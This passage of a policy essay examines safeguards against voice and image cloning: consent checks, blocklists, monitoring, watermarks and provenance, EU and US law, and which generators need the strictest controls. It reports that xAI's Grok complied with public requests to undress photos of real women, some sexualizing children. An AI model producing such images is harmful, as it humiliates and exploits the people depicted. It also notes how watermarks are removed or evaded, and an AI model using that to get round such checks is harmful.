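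The largest AI companies have also entered the market. xAI lets customers in the United States upload a sample and use the cloned voice immediately, except in Illinois, probably because of the state's strict biometric data law. Google's *Voice replication* describes a similar service for developers who use its Gemini models. When OpenAI was deciding in 2024 whether to release Voice Engine, the market was made up of small companies. By late 2026, cloning had become an ordinary feature of the big companies' developer services.

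### Faces, photographs and the Grok scandal

Restricting GPT-4o to preset voices is a simpler control than checking for consent. It stops the model from imitating real people but still lets it generate speech, which is all that most honest uses need.

Video made consent more complicated. OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025 with a social app in which people could record themselves, let chosen users make videos of them and later withdraw permission. The system was meant to keep living people out of videos they hadn't agreed to, but it didn't protect the dead. In October OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful clips. In March 2026 the company announced that it was closing Sora. The closure ended one of the few large trials of consent for faces after about half a year, though it isn't evidence that the consent system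 failed.

Photographs are harder to control, because people have good reasons to edit pictures of their friends and families. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it allowed edits to photographs of adults, set stricter rules for children and let public figures opt out. An opt-out protects only people who know about it, unlike a consent check, which protects everyone by default.

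In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the images sexualized children. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

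These images did not need to deceive anyone to humiliate the women in them. The request often appeared directly above the result, so every reader could see that the picture was fake. Neither a perfect detector nor a watermark would have prevented this harm. A laboratory that ranked its releases only by how many people they fool would put this tool near the bottom.

A ranking by deceptiveness is incomplete because it covers only the harm to people who believe a fake. An unauthorized likeness can also harm the person it depicts, even if nobody believes it. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to deceive her parent harms both of them.

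### What each safeguard stops

Some safeguards work before or while someone uses a generator, and the company can apply them only if the generator runs on its own computers.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access, starting with a few known customers | Anonymous and large-scale misuse | A dishonest or hacked customer |
| Proof of consent | Cloning a voice or face from public recordings | A clone made elsewhere, if the check is weak |
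| Blocked voices and faces | Imitations of well-known people | Imitations of everyone else |
| Usage monitoring | Repeated attempts and obvious scam scripts | Requests that look ordinary |

Lists of blocked voices do little against the frauds that cost families money, because a company can recognize a president's voice but not that of Sharon Brightwell's daughter. To block imitations of everyone, it would need a voice sample from everyone, which would create a privacy problem.

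Monitoring works best on written scripts. The federation's testers typed in several well-known scams, including an unpaid parcel fee and a boss who needs gift cards, and Speechify voiced all of them. A filter could catch these fairly easily, but not a message like "Hi, it's me, can you call me back on this number?" Privacy settings can also make monitoring harder. OpenAI won't let customers create a custom voice under its Zero Data Retention option, which limits what the company stores, but it allows that option when customers later use the voice in GPT-Live. Automated checks can still run during a call, but a later investigation would have less data to examine.

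Watermarks and provenance records take effect after the item exists. A hidden watermark is a pattern that software can find in the sound, pixels or choice of words. A provenance record is a signed description, attached to a file, of how someone made and edited it. A label is a notice that people can see or hear.

| Mark | Telephone call | Screenshot | Copied text | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
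| Hidden watermark | Sometimes survives | Often survives | Survives only in long, little-edited passages | Users can switch it off or train it away |
| Provenance record | Lost | Lost | Lost | Users needn't attach one |
| Label | Survives if spoken during the call | Survives unless cropped | Lost if the user leaves it out | Users can omit it |

An audio watermark survives a phone call only if it sits in the part of the sound that the line transmits. Even then, the person who answers has no tool to detect it. Police could check a recording later, but by then the victim's money may be gone. Watermarks work less well in text, because software needs a longer passage than most payment requests to tell a watermark from chance, and paraphrasing the message with another model usually removes the pattern.

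A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the original's provenance record. Most genuine pictures have no record either, so a missing one doesn't prove that a picture is fake. These records are more useful for confirming that something is real. An insurer could ask customers to photograph damage with an app that signs each picture, and then rely less on staff to judge pictures by eye.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer no longer sees the requests, so it cannot enforce staged access, consent checks or blocklists, or monitor use. Early users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its watermark by removing a line of code. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas a company that sells voice cloning through its own servers can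 tighten a weak consent check the next day. Publishing the weights of a voice-cloning model therefore calls for much more caution than selling access to it.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic text, sound, images and video in a form that software can detect. People and organizations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. These duties began on August 2, 2026, but companies with generators already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks.

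This should help news organizations and social networks identify material from companies that obey the law. It will do much less against fraud, because a fraudster won't disclose a deepfake, and the marks have the weaknesses described above. The Act also treats all four media alike, although it is far easier to preserve a mark in a photograph than in a short email.

The EU has dealt with the harm in the Grok case more directly. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that a ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material had begun to apply. The ban applies whether or not anyone mistakes the image for a photograph, so lawmakers have accepted that marking isn't enough for some uses.

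American rules deal mostly with particular uses of AI. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* reports that the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024. The commission did this by ruling that such voices count as "artificial" under an older law, which generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent first. The political consultant behind the fake Biden calls received a $6 million fine. The rule lets regulators punish mass calls, but a criminal who imitates one woman's daughter is already breaking fraud law and is unlikely to worry about a telephone rule.

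None of this makes a cloning company check for consent. Consumer Reports' *Let’s stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) noted that no federal law specifically prohibited cloning a person's voice without permission, although the Federal Trade Commission had banned the impersonation of businesses and government officials. The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would give people a federal right to control AI versions of their voice and likeness and a quick way to demand their removal, according to 5 Calls' *Support the NO FAKES Act to Regulate AI Replicas*. Removal would help a singer whose imitation stays online, but not the target of a scam call, which ends before anyone can request removal.

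The Consumer Federation of America cites state laws against unauthorized imitation in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington. It also argues that Speechify's checks are unfair and deceptive under existing consumer law. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told The Register there was a good argument that some cloning companies were breaking such consumer laws. If a court agreed, companies would have a legal reason to verify consent without any new statute. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

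### Medium, named person or live use

Companies and regulators could apply the strictest safeguards to certain media, to any generator that can imitate a named person, or to any that can do so live.

Restricting by medium is the simplest approach. A company can offer text freely and limit audio without working out what makes a voice dangerous, and cloned voices seem to add more to fraud than fluent emails. But a limit on audio would also cover a synthetic voice that reads articles to a blind person, and it might not cover a face-swapping tool that makes no sound. It would be out of date whenever a generator in another medium improved. Many models also now handle several media, and frauds like the one at Arup combine them.

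Restricting releases by their ability to imitate a named person fits the harm better. This approach covers cloned voices, face swaps and photographs altered to make someone appear nude, but doesn't restrict most train announcements and audiobooks. It also gives developers a specific condition to verify, that the person being copied has agreed.

A consent rule misses frauds that don't copy anyone, such as a call from a supposed bank employee or weeks of messages from an invented admirer. Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs complained that the company advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices". OpenAI lets every developer create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, and forbids them to request the voice of a real person. With an invented voice, there is no one whose consent can be checked, so preventing fraud depends more on monitoring.

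The case for restricting live use is that a live impostor can answer questions and persuade a doubtful victim. Hassan's letter quotes researchers at the security company NCC Group, who called real-time voice conversion "a key requirement" for voice phishing. Real-time conversion probably isn't strictly required, because a recording seems to have been enough at Arup and a few sentences were enough to deceive Brightwell. The sexualized Grok images weren't live either, so a rule that covered only live systems might not have covered any of the three cases.

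Live use is better treated as a reason to add safeguards to a generator that can already copy a real person. In the expected-loss model, live use can make the victim more likely to believe the caller and, if an AI agent places the calls, increase the number of attempts.

On this view, any generator that can copy a particular person's voice, face or body should require proof that the person agreed, whatever the medium. If it can also hold a live conversation, the developer should know who its customers are, release the product in stages and watch for misuse. A tool such as GPT-Live with a cloned voice and a telephone connection would need the strictest safeguards, and OpenAI's decision to limit cloned voices to approved customers is reasonable. Generators that produce ordinary prose or voices that don't imitate a particular person could be sold to anyone, with monitoring for mass fraud. Sexual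 images of real people need a separate prohibition, because labelling them as AI-generated doesn't remove the harm.

### Does holding back one product help?

One objection to withholding Voice Engine is that a fraudster could buy a voice clone elsewhere for $5. Some cloning software, such as XTTSv2, is free to download, and NCC Group found that people with "limited technical and financial means" could clone voices live. A commentator for GZERO Media also doubted that OpenAI needed a limited trial to learn about the dangers, because criminals had already used imitated voices to deceive parents.

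This is mostly right about this one product. Nobody has shown that OpenAI reduced fraud in 2024 and 2025 by withholding Voice Engine, and a large effect would be surprising. The delay also had a downside, since other patients who had lost their voices might have used the model.

Gedye acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters, but still thought it worth pressing American companies to do better. One reason is that criminals differ in skill. Descript's consent statement won't stop someone who can install and run a model at home, but it might stop someone who wants a clone in five minutes on a phone. How much such safeguards would reduce fraud depends heavily on how many fraudsters are in each group, which is unknown.

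Every seller can raise the same objection, pointing to the others and concluding that its own release adds almost no marginal uplift. If they all reason this way, none of them will check for consent. This is a reason to adopt a rule that covers the whole market instead of leaving the matter to each company. A shared rule would also fix the weakness in OpenAI's consent sentence, which a fraudster can defeat only with a clone from a less careful supplier.

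Consent rules cannot control voice models that people have already downloaded. The only remaining protection against those copies is for people to verify calls by calling back and for banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. OpenAI called for banks to do this in 2024, and its limited release of Voice Engine made sense mainly as a way to give them time to act.
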